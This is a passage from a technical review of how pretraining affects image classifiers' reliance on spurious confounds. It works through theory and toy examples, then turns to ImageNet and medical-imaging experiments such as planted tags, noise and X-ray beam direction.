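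The two theoretical results are compatible. In the task with 300 numbers, the core feature has no noise, so a weight of 1 on it and 0 on everything else fits the data perfectly, and even training on squared error would find that solution. In the clusters, every cue is noisy, and the best linear predictor of the source labels would give more weight to the larger cluster. Hermann and colleagues subtract the best classifier's reliance on a cue, so they would count little or none of this extra weight as bias. Their linear networks probably showed so little bias because they were trained on squared error and had no noise inputs they could use to memorise exceptions.

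Shah and colleagues' experiments are harder to reconcile with the margin explanation. In their artificial data, a classifier that combined the simple and complex cues would have kept examples much further from its decision boundary than one that used only the simple cue. A preference for large margins, at least in this sense, would therefore have led the networks to combine the cues, but they used only the simple one.

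Margin control is unlikely to help when a confound is perfect in the source, as in Dead Pixel CIFAR. Suppose the shortcut cue in the 300-number task always matched the label. Then the core feature, the shortcut cue and any mixture of the two could all give equal margins. The max-margin solution would weight the cues in proportion to their size, so the shortcut cue, which is ten times as large, would get ten times the weight and contribute about 100 times as much to the output. When the source data has no exceptions that favour the core feature, the cue the network prefers depends on availability.

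### Learning cues that predict nothing

A network can also fail on the target because of cues that never predicted the label. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied examples made of core features, whose sign follows the label, and background features, whose strength is unrelated to it. The background strengths are always positive in the source and negative in the target. Seeing these features does not change the odds of the label in either domain, so they are not source-only confounds, and a classifier could ignore them without losing accuracy.

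Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network learns background features even when they don't help distinguish the classes. A ReLU unit learns only from examples that activate it, and early in training many units come to respond almost entirely to one class. Every example of that class also contains some background, so the updates that strengthen a unit's response to the core features also strengthen its response to the background. In a linear network, examples of the other class would cancel this effect by pushing the background weights in the opposite direction.

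This does no harm in the source, where the network's error falls almost to zero. In the target, the negative background reduces the input to each of these units and can switch a unit off entirely. The unit then stops responding to the core features too, so the target error stays high.

The evidence that this matters in large networks is only suggestive. When Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 images with red borders unrelated to the label, visualisations of its features showed clear colour differences. They also trained randomly initialised networks to copy the internal representations of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions that performs unusually well when the data change. On shifted versions of ImageNet, the copies gained only about half of CLIP's advantage over ordinary networks. Zhang and colleagues argue that confounds cannot easily explain the remaining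 gap, since the copies should have inherited any confounds in the representations. The gap could also arise because the copies learned to imitate CLIP only on the kinds of images they were trained on.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that pretraining on sufficiently varied data reduces this problem. They suggest that it keeps the background features but represents them more linearly, so they are less likely to interfere with the core features. If so, pretraining could lower the target error, and with it the negative transfer gap G, even when the source contains no confound.

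## How does pretraining change which cue is used?

Source data rarely determine every weight in a network. Training changes the weights that affect the answers on source examples and leaves the rest close to their initial values. Those other weights can still affect the answers on target examples. A pretrained network and a randomly initialised one can therefore give the same answers on all the source data but different answers on the target data.

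*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) proves an exact version of this for logistic regression, a classifier simple enough that one can write down what training does and doesn't change.

### What training leaves alone

Logistic regression multiplies each number in the input x by a weight, adds up the results, and answers +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total, w·x. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, summed over the source examples:

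L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−y w·x))

The theorem has two conditions. The source inputs must lie in a subspace W with fewer dimensions than the full input, so that there is at least one direction in which they have no extent. If every source photograph shows a daytime scene, for example, an input number that only night scenes make non-zero will always be zero. The loss must also have a minimum. Gradient descent with a suitable learning rate then ends at

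w_final = w_source + (the part of w_initial perpendicular to W)

where w_source lies in W and depends only on the source data.

The proof rests on the form of the gradient, which is a sum of source inputs, each multiplied by some number:

∇L(w) = −Σ y x / (1 + exp(y w·x))

Every update therefore moves the weights within W, so the part of the weights perpendicular to W never changes. That part doesn't affect training either, because its product with any source input is zero. Inside W the loss curves upwards in every direction, so only one point minimises it, and gradient descent reaches that point from any start. Adding that point to the unchanged perpendicular part gives the formula.

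The starting weights don't affect the final model's predictions on inputs inside W, so pretraining can neither help nor hurt there, but they can matter a great deal outside W. Cohen-Wang and colleagues infer that pretraining should improve robustness only when the shift is out-of-support, and they tested this rule of thumb on images. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the starting weights that survive training are good ones, and they acknowledge that pretraining can also make a model extrapolate worse. The starting weights could therefore help or hurt in Dead Pixel CIFAR, where the shift is out-of-support.

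### Two cues and two starting points

A hypothetical example with two cues illustrates this. The grey pixel p and the object o each equal +1 or −1. The model receives p and 0.5·o as inputs, where the factor of 0.5 makes the object less available to a model that starts from zero. In the source, p, o and the label y are always equal. In the target, p still equals y, but o is random. As in Dead Pixel CIFAR, the pixel is the core feature and the object is the source-only confound.

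Suppose training minimises the squared error. Every source input is either (1, 0.5) or (−1, −0.5), so training can only move the weights parallel to the line through those two points. It stops when w₁ + 0.5·w₂ = 1, because every source answer is then exactly right. Many pairs of weights satisfy that equation, and the starting point determines which one training reaches.

| | Start at (0, 0), "from scratch" | Start at (0, 1.5), "pretrained" |
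|---|---|---|
| Final weights | (0.8, 0.4) | (0.2, 1.6) |
| Contribution of the pixel | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Contribution of the object | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Source accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Target accuracy | 100% | 50% |

Both models fit the source with zero error. In the target, the first model's output is 0.8·p + 0.2·o, which always has the sign of p. The second model's output is 0.2·p + 0.8·o, which always has the sign of o, so it is right half the time. The negative transfer gap G is +50 points.

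The theorem's decomposition explains the second column. The starting weights (0, 1.5) are the sum of (0.6, 0.3), which lies along the source inputs, and (−0.6, 1.2), which is perpendicular to them. Training replaces the first part with (0.8, 0.4) and leaves the second unchanged, so the final weights are (0.2, 1.6).

More generally, starting at (0, b) gives final contributions of 0.8 − 0.4b from the pixel and 0.2 + 0.4b from the object. The contributions change smoothly as b grows, but target accuracy stays at 100% until they are equal, at b = 0.75, and then drops to 50%. Pretraining can therefore shift a model partway towards a confound without affecting its target accuracy, while a slightly larger shift can cause a large drop.

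If we keep both trained models and the source data but change the target so that o equals y and p is random, the object becomes the core feature and the pixel becomes the confound. The from-scratch model then gets 50% and the pretrained one gets 100%, so G is −50 points.

### Exceptions in the source

A perfect confound is an extreme case. Suppose instead that o disagrees with y in 10% of the source examples, while p is still always right. The source inputs no longer lie on a single line, so only the weights (1, 0) minimise the error. With enough training, both models ignore the object and score 100% on the target.

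"Enough" can be a lot, though. The speed of learning depends on the eigenvalues of the matrix of average products of the inputs:

- average of p² = 1
- average of p × 0.5·o = 0.4
- average of (0.5·o)² = 0.25

The eigenvalues are 1.173 and 0.077, so error shrinks about 15 times as quickly in the fast direction as in the slow one. The fast direction roughly corresponds to strengthening both cues together, and the slow one corresponds to trading one cue for the other. Exceptions in the source correct the model's preference between the cues, but only at the slow rate.

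With a learning rate of 0.1 and half the mean squared error as the loss, the model that starts at (0, 1.5) removes 95% of its error in the fast direction in 24 steps. At that point the pixel contributes 0.40 and the object 0.67, so the object still determines the prediction. The model therefore gets every exception wrong and scores 90% on the source and 50% on the target. The pixel's contribution overtakes the object's at step 55, and the model takes 389 steps to remove 95% of its error in the slow direction. For the model that starts at (0, 0), the pixel determines the prediction from the first step.

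Because of the exceptions, every pairing in the target also occurs in the source, so this shift is in-support. The starting point should not matter in the long run, but after short training it matters as much as before. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call such shifts "close" to out-of-support, and suggest that this is why pretraining helped somewhat in one of their image tests, where a confound held in 90% of the source.

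### How long does the starting point matter?

The example uses squared error because the theorem's second condition fails for cross-entropy with a perfect cue. The loss keeps falling as the margins grow, so it has no minimum and the weights keep growing. The perpendicular part of the starting weights still doesn't change, but the rest of the model eventually outgrows it.

In the perfectly confounded example with cross-entropy, the model that starts at (0, 1.5) switches from the object to the pixel when its margins reach 2, which takes about 50 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. The number of steps rises steeply with the strength of the initial preference for the object, because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the margins grow. From (0, 10), the margins must reach 13.3, which takes about 5 million steps. So the choice of loss determines whether a model can ever lose its initial preference,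 but even if it can, a strong preference may survive any realistic amount of training.

The choice of loss might also explain a result that seems to contradict the theorem. In the one-pixel experiments of Wu, Chen and colleagues, a network that already classified clean CIFAR-10 images well still came to rely on an added pixel after further training. With squared error, a model that already gives exactly the right outputs has zero gradient, so training doesn't change it. With cross-entropy, larger margins always reduce the loss further, and using a very available cue is a quick way to increase them.

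Weight decay also weakens the influence of the starting point, because it shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, including the part that the source data cannot affect. This is usually slow. At the settings in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.0001, plain gradient descent would shrink that part by one ten-millionth per step. In the two-cue example with squared error, the model starting at (0, 1.5) switches to the pixel only after that part has halved, which would take about 7 million steps at this rate.

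### A new classifier on old features

In the two-cue example, unlike in ordinary fine-tuning, the pretrained model starts with a weight that links the object directly to the label. In practice, the new task has different classes, so people usually replace the pretrained network's final layer with one that starts from zero or small random weights. This keeps the pretrained features but removes any link between the object and the new label.

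That is enough to produce the same reversal. Suppose that pretraining strengthens the network's response to the object, so that the final layer receives p and 2·o instead of p and 0.5·o. Start the final layer at (0, 0) and train it on the perfectly confounded source. It ends at (0.2, 0.4), so that the pixel contributes 0.2 and the object contributes 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. These are the same contributions as before, without any head start in the weights. If s is the factor on the object, its share of the output is

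s² / (1 + s²)

which is 20% when s is 0.5, 50% when s is 1 and 80% when s is 2. Doubling the strength of a feature can therefore have much more than twice the effect on the balance between cues.

For deep networks, the neural tangent kernel combines the two routes. Take a network so wide that its kernel K stays fixed, and train it on squared error until it fits the source inputs X and their labels Y. Its output on a new input x is then

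f_final(x) = f_start(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f_start(X))

Pretraining can change which cue is used through f_start, the outputs before training, or through K. If the pretrained network's final layer is set to zero, f_start = 0, so pretraining can affect the cue only through K. Freezing the features keeps K fixed throughout training, whereas full fine-tuning can change it.

The starting point can also influence the trained weights far more in a deep network than in the two-cue model. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. If the network behaves like a linear model around its starting point, the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with ten outputs each, can constrain at most 500,000 directions in weight space, which leaves at least 95% of them unconstrained. This is a rough count, because real networks are not linear.

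### When pretraining favours the core feature

Lim, Kim and Moon's experiment is nearly a mirror image of Dead Pixel CIFAR. The task was to tell dogs from cats. In the training photographs, 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs had dark coats; in the test photographs, half of each did. The animal is the core feature and coat colour is the source-only confound.

The randomly initialised ResNet-18 followed the shortcut, while the pretrained one followed the animal more. The availability formula gave matching results. The shortcut labels had higher availability than the true labels for the random network, both early and late in training, and consistently lower availability for the pretrained one. The team set the final layers to zero in the ResNet-18 experiments, so the difference probably came from the features and not from a ready-made link to the labels.

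The "shortcut label" here separates dark cats from everything else, including dark dogs. It therefore differs from the true label only for light-coloured cats, which make up a quarter of the test images. If a network's predictions match the shortcut labels better than the true ones, it must have called most of the light cats dogs. The comparison does not show whether it also called dark dogs cats, as a network that used only colour would.

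The learning rate is a bigger worry, because the paper lists 0.001 for its networks, which is ordinary for fine-tuning but low for training from scratch. In the two-cue example with exceptions, a model trained too little keeps using whichever cue it favoured first. The randomly initialised ResNet-18 could learn that colour was unreliable only from the exceptions, which made up 5% of the data, and a higher rate might have let it do so in the time it had. The direction of the result is easy to believe, but its size could depend heavily on these settings.

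### Blur filters

In the *CUDA* experiment, the object is again the core feature, and the confound is the blur filter applied to each class. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the filtered CIFAR-10 images scored 18.5% on clean images, and a separate set of three runs averaged 21.3%. The pretrained network scored 42.4% after fine-tuning.

The low scores come mainly from the association between filter and class rather than from the blur itself, at least when training from scratch. In a control experiment, the team applied a single filter to every class, and accuracy on clean images was 90.5%, compared with 94.7% after training on clean images. Blur therefore lowers accuracy by about 4 points, and the association lowers it by about 72 more.

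The from-scratch network very strongly preferred the filter to the object. It scored 99.9% on test images that carried the right filter for their class. When each class carried the next class's filter instead, so that filter and object disagreed, accuracy fell to 2.5%, well below the 10% expected from guessing.

Taken at face value, the scores on clean images make G about −24 points, but the two networks were trained very differently. The from-scratch network trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data) with an initial learning rate of 0.1, and the pretrained one for 15 epochs at 0.001. Short training at a low learning rate would preserve an initial preference for the object, so some of the advantage may come from the schedule rather than the pretrained weights. A fair comparison would run both networks at several learning rates and lengths of training.

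The pretrained network scored slightly higher with frozen features (48.2%) than with full fine-tuning, perhaps because full fine-tuning made the features more sensitive to the filters. The score was still low, which suggests that features learned from ordinary photographs carry some information about blur that a new classifier can use. These features may also be poorly suited to CIFAR-10's tiny images, which would lower the score even without the confound.

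The from-scratch network recovered quickly when some of the training images had no filter, scoring 85.6% with 20% clean images. Training on those clean images alone gave 84.3%, so the filtered images neither helped nor hurt much. Because the clean images lack the filter, the network has to use the object to classify them. They do not contradict the filter in the way that exceptions do in the two-cue example.

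### Shape, texture and colour

In these experiments, researchers planted particular confounds. Knowing which kinds of cue pretraining favours in general would help predict its effect on a new task. The best-known claim about this comes from Geirhos and colleagues, who tested networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Networks trained on ImageNet tended to classify these images by texture.

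Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that those images put the texture all over the background as well, which gave it an unfair advantage, and that the "texture" still contained pieces of outline. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks, the family that includes ResNets.) They removed one cue at a time instead. To disrupt shape, they cut images into a grid of squares and shuffled them. To reduce texture, they smoothed fine detail while keeping edges, and to remove colour, they converted images to greyscale. They then measured how much accuracy survived:

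relative accuracy = (accuracy without the cue − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

In a comparison on four sets of ordinary photographs, ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch lost more accuracy than ones pretrained on ImageNet when colour or texture was missing, and they also did worse under mild shuffling. Under heavy shuffling, however, they did better than the pretrained networks in several cases, most clearly on photographs of flowers, apparently because they could rely on colour and texture. Pretraining thus seems to make networks rely more on shape and less on colour and texture.

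The shift was similar for satellite and aerial images. Pretrained networks lost up to 7% more under shuffling, and up to 20% less when texture or colour was missing. Medical images showed no consistent pattern. Pretraining made networks more sensitive to shape on blood cell images, but more sensitive to texture on tissue slides. Pretraining therefore tends to favour shape on images that resemble ImageNet's, but not reliably on others.

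Several problems weaken the comparison. The networks trained from scratch were only 52% accurate on intact flower images, compared with 92% for the pretrained networks, and a weak classifier may be fragile for reasons unrelated to any one cue. Shuffling also adds artificial edges. A standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 0.07 on images shuffled in an 8×8 grid, and drawing the grid lines over intact images was enough to lower its score to 0.54. The smoothing removed only about half of the texture by the team's own measures, which matters more for ranking the cues than for comparing two networks on the same images.

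The training recipe can matter as much as pretraining. Two ResNet-50 networks were trained on ImageNet from random weights. When a 6×6 shuffle disrupted local shape, the first kept 28% of its accuracy, and the second, trained with a more modern recipe that used stronger data augmentation and longer training, kept 62%. Among vision transformers of about the same size, one pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet kept 64%, and one trained only on the standard version kept 73%. These gaps are a good reason to distrust any comparison, like the one with blur filters, in which pretraining and the recipe change together.

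Removing a cue also tests something different from setting two cues against each other. In the two-cue example with a perfect confound, setting p to zero removes the pixel and leaves the from-scratch model with an output of 0.2·o, which still has the right sign on every source example. Removing the object instead leaves 0.8·p, which is also always right. The pretrained model likewise gets every source example right with either cue removed. Removing cues would therefore show no difference between the two models, even though one scores 100% on the target and the other 50%.

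Burgert and colleagues regard their approach as the better measure of what a network depends on in natural images, and they may be right. Their results show which cues a pretrained network can do without, but they are weaker evidence about which cue it will follow when two disagree. The damage from a source-only confound comes largely from such conflicts, for example a frog with a ship's pixel or a light-coloured cat.

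### The sign of the effect

In the cases where the cues are known, pretraining raises the target error when it favours the confound and lowers it when it favours the core feature.

| Case | Core feature | Source-only confound | Cue that pretraining favours | Effect of pretraining on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-cue illustration | Pixel | Object | Object | Harmful |
| Dead Pixel CIFAR | Grey pixel | Object | Object | Harmful |
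| Dogs and cats | Animal | Coat colour | Animal | Helpful |
| Filtered CIFAR-10 | Object | Blur filter | Object | Helpful, but the training schedules differed |

In all three experiments, pretraining made networks rely more on the object, which helped only where the object determined the label. So whether a pretrained network is robust or fragile depends on the task.

The rule is only useful if one can tell which cue pretraining favours without first looking at the target error. Otherwise it can explain any result after the fact. The favoured cue is easy to guess for object recognition, but often not for tissue slides or aerial images. One can compute the availability formula from the pretrained weights before any fine-tuning, but it can't distinguish the cues on source data if the confound is perfect. The formula uses the labels that a cue implies for a set of examples, and on the source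 examples these labels are identical for both cues, so the availabilities are too. Comparing the cues requires images from outside the source, for which they imply different labels.

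## Does pretraining help or hurt against confounds in real images?

For ordinary photographs, the best evidence is that pretraining helps networks handle unfamiliar kinds of image but does little to stop them relying on confounds. The evidence for medical images is mixed, partly because the comparisons with randomly initialised networks are weak.

Most of the evidence on photographs comes from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who tested whether their theorem about logistic regression carries over to large networks. They compared 78 networks trained from scratch on ImageNet with 55 that were pretrained on other data and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. ImageNet is therefore the source data here, whereas in most of the experiments so far it was the pretraining data. The largest pretrained network had a billion weights and was pretrained on two billion captioned images.

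The team tested all the networks on two targets. ImageNet-V2 is a newer set of photographs that closely resembles ImageNet, and ImageNet Sketch contains sketches of the same classes.

### Comparing networks at equal source accuracy

Pretrained networks often do better on both the source and the target. To separate general accuracy from resistance to the shift, Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured *effective robustness*, which is accuracy on the target beyond what networks trained from scratch reach at the same source accuracy.

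The measure relies on a regularity. For many shifts, the source accuracy of a from-scratch network predicts its target accuracy closely, whatever its architecture or training settings. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, plotting Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) against Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) gives nearly a straight line. With a and b as the slope and intercept of that line,

predicted target accuracy = Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b)

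effective robustness = actual target accuracy − predicted target accuracy

The best of the 55 pretrained networks had an effective robustness of only 1.80 percentage points on ImageNet-V2, but some of the same networks had a substantial advantage on ImageNet Sketch.

Pretraining can lower the target error even when effective robustness is low. Suppose that a = 1 and b = −0.5, and that a network scores 75% on the source from scratch and 85% with pretraining. The line predicts target accuracies of 56.9% and 70.4%. If both predictions are correct, effective robustness is zero, but the negative transfer gap G is −13.5 points. If the pretrained network instead scored 65% on the target, its effective robustness would be −5.4 points and G would still be −8.1. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore test whether pretraining gives extra protection against a shift, which is a stricter test than whether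 it lowers the target error.

### Four planted shifts

ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet Sketch differ from ImageNet in many ways at once, so the team also made four shifts of their own by altering ImageNet:

| Shift | Source | Target | Type | Effective robustness of pretrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half the images have a tint specific to their class, the rest a random tint | Every image has a random tint | In-support | Close to zero |
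| Label shift | 500 classes are four times as common as the other 500 | The frequencies are reversed | In-support | Close to zero |
| Unseen tint | No tint | Every image has a random tint | Out-of-support | Substantial |
| Flip | Images are the right way up | Images are upside down | Out-of-support | Substantial |

A tinted pixel is a mixture of 75% of its original value and 25% of the tint's colour.

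Every network was a ViT-B/32, a standard vision transformer. As a baseline, the team trained one from scratch on each source and measured it at different stages of training. They fine-tuned two pretrained versions, CLIP and AugReg, in several ways, such as training all the layers at once or training a new classifier first, and compared them with the baseline. Other reasonable settings gave similar results. Making the tint or the class imbalance stronger or weaker also left effective robustness close to zero.

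Only the spurious tint is a source-only confound where the object is the core feature. Label shift changes how common the classes are but adds no misleading cue. So the evidence from planted confounds comes from a single cue, which had many exceptions. Around 650,000 source images had a random tint, and a network that used only the tint could be right at most about half the time.

With that many exceptions, the starting weights would also have little lasting effect in the two-cue example. Pretraining did reduce reliance on coat colour in Lim, Kim and Moon's experiment with dogs and cats, perhaps because only 5% of the source images were exceptions.

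The baseline is also less reliable if the pretrained networks were more accurate on the source than the from-scratch network ever became, because their predicted scores then depend on extending the line beyond the data. This problem affects the comparison with 78 different networks less.

### Natural shifts

Cohen-Wang and colleagues then divided real targets into in-support and out-of-support parts. They trained a classifier to tell source images from target images and used it to estimate how likely each target image was to have come from the source. For example, a very realistic sketch could count as in-support, while an obvious line drawing would be out-of-support.

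The 55 pretrained networks had much higher effective robustness on the out-of-support parts of ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes. On ImageNet-V2 they had very little on either part. The team suggests that ImageNet-V2 may be difficult because it has more hard examples, not because its images look new. This is plausible, but it was proposed after the fact and makes the theory harder to refute. The theory holds that pretraining could help on out-of-support images, and whenever it doesn't, one can always say that novelty was not the problem.

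They conclude, as a rule of thumb, that pretraining can help with extrapolation but not with biases in the source data. "Extrapolation" here means handling images that are new relative to the source data, even if the pretraining data contains similar ones. Billions of images from the web must include many drawings and paintings, so some of the networks probably did well on sketches because they were pretrained on sketches. If so, pretraining should help much less with a kind of image that is missing from both datasets.

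Two further experiments support the rule on more realistic tasks. One trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. In these photographs, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a network can use a person's sex as a cue. Every combination of sex and hair colour occurs in the source, so changing their proportions is an in-support shift. Networks trained from scratch had high overall accuracy but very low accuracy on the worst-scoring of the four combinations. At the same overall accuracy, a pretrained CLIP network fine-tuned on CelebA did little better on its worst combination, although fine-tuning CLIP on just 64 specially edited examples worked well.

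The other experiment used satellite images, with source images from 2002–2012 and target images from 2016–2017. Models were scored on accuracy in the region where they did worst, so they had to handle both newer images and regions that were rare in the source. Pretraining improved effective robustness, and so did retraining the final layer on data balanced across regions. The two methods corrected mostly different images, and combining them corrected most of the images that either corrected alone. This is good evidence that pretraining and rebalancing address different failures, at least on this task.

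### Where Dead Pixel CIFAR fits

Pretraining made a difference on Dead Pixel CIFAR even though its source data are biased, with the object always matching the grey pixel. This fits the rule of thumb because a perfect confound is also an extrapolation problem. The Dead Pixel source includes frogs only with pixel 6, whereas the spurious tint source includes images of each class with many different tints. Most of the Dead Pixel target is therefore out-of-support, so the starting weights can matter.

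They can also hurt, as they did there. Cohen-Wang and colleagues were unlikely to see this harm because all their ImageNet tests used object labels, which suit features that respond to objects.

If every image in the spurious tint source had its class's tint, that shift would also become out-of-support, because the source would contain no goldfish, for example, with another class's tint. Pretraining would probably help then, since the object is the core feature, even though the source would be more biased. "Extrapolation" and "bias" are therefore poor names for two separate categories. The effect of pretraining depends on whether the source contains enough examples in which the cues disagree and, if it doesn't, on which cue the starting weights favour.

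### ImageNet or medical pretraining

In medical images the label rarely names an everyday object, so it is harder to guess which cue pretraining will favour. Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Source Matters*, planted confounds in X-rays and CT scans and compared three starting points: weights learned on ImageNet, weights learned on RadImageNet, and random weights. RadImageNet is a collection of CT, MRI and ultrasound images. ("Source" in the paper's title means the pretraining data.)

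The datasets were small, as they often are in medicine. Two tasks involved finding masses or other lesions in the lung, with 248 chest X-rays and 500 CT images for training and validation. A third task, with 400 chest X-rays, was to detect atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.

They tried four confounds:

- a small text tag near the upper left corner
- denoising, which removed the finest detail
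- Poisson noise, the graininess of images taken with a low dose of radiation
- the patient's sex

The denoising and the noise were too faint to see. The team applied each of these, and the tag, to between 0% and 100% of the positive source images (those showing the disease). In the target, they altered all the negative images instead. This is a harsher test than the definition of a source-only confound requires, because the cue predicts the wrong label in the target when it only has to be uninformative there. A network that ranked target images by the tag alone would have an AUC of 0, whereas an uninformative cue would give 0.5.

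The results for CT scans were striking. The last column below is a rough estimate of how far the cue pushed a network's scores towards "diseased". It assumes that the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the network's ability to detect the disease itself does not change. Then

push = √2 · [Φ⁻¹(AUC without the confound in the source) − Φ⁻¹(AUC with it)]

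| Confound | Pretraining data | Target AUC without the confound in the source | Target AUC with it | Push, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | ImageNet | 0.84 | 0.02 | 4.3 |
| Tag | RadImageNet | 0.84 | 0.22 | 2.5 |
| Denoising | ImageNet | 0.70 | 0.01 | 4.0 |
| Denoising | RadImageNet | 0.83 | 0.60 | 1.0 |

The estimates are probably too high, since a network that has found an easy cue may learn less about the disease. Still, they show that RadImageNet weights didn't prevent the network from using the tag. The network's AUC of 0.22 is far below chance.

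On X-rays, the ImageNet networks also lost more than the RadImageNet ones when the confound was a tag, denoising or the patient's sex. With sex, the most realistic of the confounds, the gap between them shrank by 0.12 on average but was still statistically significant. These results are for ResNet-50, but three other convolutional networks gave similar ones.

This pattern fits the theory about support. No healthy patient's scan in the source has a tag, however many of the diseased patients' scans do. The network can learn to recognise the disease from diseased patients' untagged scans, but it has no examples from which to learn that a healthy patient's scan can have a tag. The starting weights can therefore have a large effect.

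Juodelyte and colleagues suggest that letters help identify some ImageNet classes, such as computer keyboards, whereas tags in RadImageNet are not consistently associated with particular classes. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it by removing letters from ImageNet.

Medical pretraining did not help with every confound. On X-rays, networks with ImageNet and RadImageNet weights relied on Poisson noise about equally, but on CT scans, RadImageNet weights made networks more robust to it. The noise is independent from pixel to pixel in X-rays but forms streaks in CT scans. To check whether this mattered, the team added pixel-by-pixel noise to the CT scans, and RadImageNet's advantage remained. They suggest that RadImageNet did not help on X-rays because it contains none. When the X-ray confound was the amount of noise instead of its presence, networks relied on it less, presumably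 because two levels of noise are harder to tell apart.

### What happened with random weights?

These results don't show that ImageNet pretraining is worse than no pretraining. On X-rays with planted artefacts, the target AUC of the randomly initialised networks hardly changed as the confound became more common, apparently because they had learned too little from so few X-rays to pick up even an easy shortcut. Juodelyte and colleagues explain that these networks tended to call every image negative, which was right for 70% of the images. On the CT task, which had equal numbers of positive and negative images, the randomly initialised networks' performance fell about as much as that of networks with ImageNet weights.

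The CT results are best read as showing that RadImageNet pretraining reduced reliance on the planted confounds, while ImageNet pretraining made little difference. This is a much weaker criticism of ImageNet than the comparison with RadImageNet alone suggests.

The training settings could also explain some of the differences. Every network used a learning rate of 0.00001, which is very low for random weights and may not suit RadImageNet weights either. Juodelyte (2024), in *From Cats to CTs*, recommends higher learning rates and longer training when fine-tuning from RadImageNet than from ImageNet. The RadImageNet networks in *Source Matters* did train for longer, at 141 epochs on average compared with 72, because training continued until the validation score had not improved for 30 epochs. But a network that adapts slowly could still look robust because it has not fully learned the shortcut.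 Repeating the experiment at several learning rates would help rule this out.

ImageNet and RadImageNet weights gave similar AUCs on new images that contained the same confound as the source, so ordinary tests would not have revealed their difference in vulnerability to it. *Revisiting Hidden Representations in Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging* (Juodelyte, 2023), an earlier comparison on seven medical tasks, found that ImageNet weights tended to do better. Someone who chose weights by ordinary test scores could therefore easily pick the ones that make a network more vulnerable to a confound.

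### Editing the pretraining images

If pretraining affects a model's reliance on a confound by making some features stronger, changing the pretraining images should change that reliance. Lu, Juodelyte and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Exploring connections of spectral analysis and transfer learning in medical imaging*, using confounds defined by spatial frequency. Low frequencies represent broad shapes and gradual changes in brightness, while high frequencies represent fine detail and grain.

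The team pretrained ResNet-50s on ImageNet and RadImageNet, which have 1.2 million and 1 million training images. They then fine-tuned the models on two tasks with 375 training images each: telling benign from malignant nodules in CT scans, and healthy from injured ligaments in knee MRI scans. The confound was noise in the CT scans and denoising in the MRI scans. As in *Source Matters*, it appeared with positive labels in the source and negative labels in the target.

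To find out which frequencies a network responds to, Lu and colleagues calculated how much its loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. This gives a gradient map X the size of the image. They then added up the strength of each frequency ω in all directions φ:

PSD(ω) = ∫₀^{2π} |F(X)(ω cos φ, ω sin φ)| dφ

where F is the Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves of different frequencies. They call the resulting profile the network's "learning priority".

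The ImageNet network responded more to middle and high frequencies, and the RadImageNet network more to low ones. Both profiles shifted towards higher frequencies during fine-tuning but kept much of their original shape. The planted noise and denoising mainly affected middle and high frequencies, so they overlapped more with the ImageNet network's profile. The ImageNet network also relied more on these confounds.

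That correlation alone would be weak evidence, since ImageNet and RadImageNet differ in many ways. The editing experiment is more persuasive. In natural and medical images, low frequencies are usually much stronger than high ones. Lu and colleagues rescaled the RadImageNet images so that every frequency had the same strength, while keeping each image's overall brightness and contrast. They also removed the high frequencies from the ImageNet images. Then they pretrained new networks on the edited images.

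The two edits had opposite effects, as predicted. The network pretrained on edited RadImageNet now picked up the shortcut. The network pretrained on edited ImageNet became about as robust as the one pretrained on the original RadImageNet, and sometimes more so.

This shows that the content of the pretraining images can change how much a network later relies on a confound, even when the fine-tuning data stay the same. Pretraining on sharper images may strengthen features that respond to fine detail, making noise easier to use as a cue. This would be similar to the two-cue example, where a stronger object feature made the network rely more on the object.

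But the ImageNet half of the experiment also changed the labels. Many of ImageNet's thousand classes were too hard to tell apart without fine detail, so the team merged them into three: living things, artefacts and miscellaneous. A network trained to separate only three broad classes may learn fewer features of every kind. Pretraining another network on the same three classes with unfiltered images would separate the filter's effect from the merging's. The RadImageNet half does not have this problem.

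The edit worked because the confound was fine-grained. If the confound were a large shadow or a difference in overall brightness, favouring low frequencies might make a network rely on it more.

Lu and colleagues also trained networks from random weights, but the performance of these networks varied widely across the five data splits, so even a high average on the target would be weak evidence that random weights are more robust. The experiment is strong evidence that the choice of pretraining data matters, but it can't be used to estimate G reliably.

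### Pneumonia at another hospital

Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020) provide a better comparison, using a larger dataset. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, they trained pneumonia networks from both ImageNet and random weights, which Zech and colleagues had not done. They used 191,229 frontal chest X-rays from Stanford as the source and MIMIC-CXR, a collection of X-rays from a different hospital system, as the target. The same algorithm had labelled both sets from radiologists' reports, so differences in labelling method should not explain a drop in performance.

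The suspected confound was the direction of the X-ray beam, which can pass through the chest from front to back, as with portable scanners, or from back to front. Sicker patients are more likely to need a portable scanner, so front-to-back images usually show more disease. In the Stanford data, pneumonia was instead more common in back-to-front images (3.9%) than in front-to-back ones (2.1%).

| Network | Starting weights | AUC at Stanford | AUC on MIMIC-CXR | Loss |
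|---|---|---|---|---|
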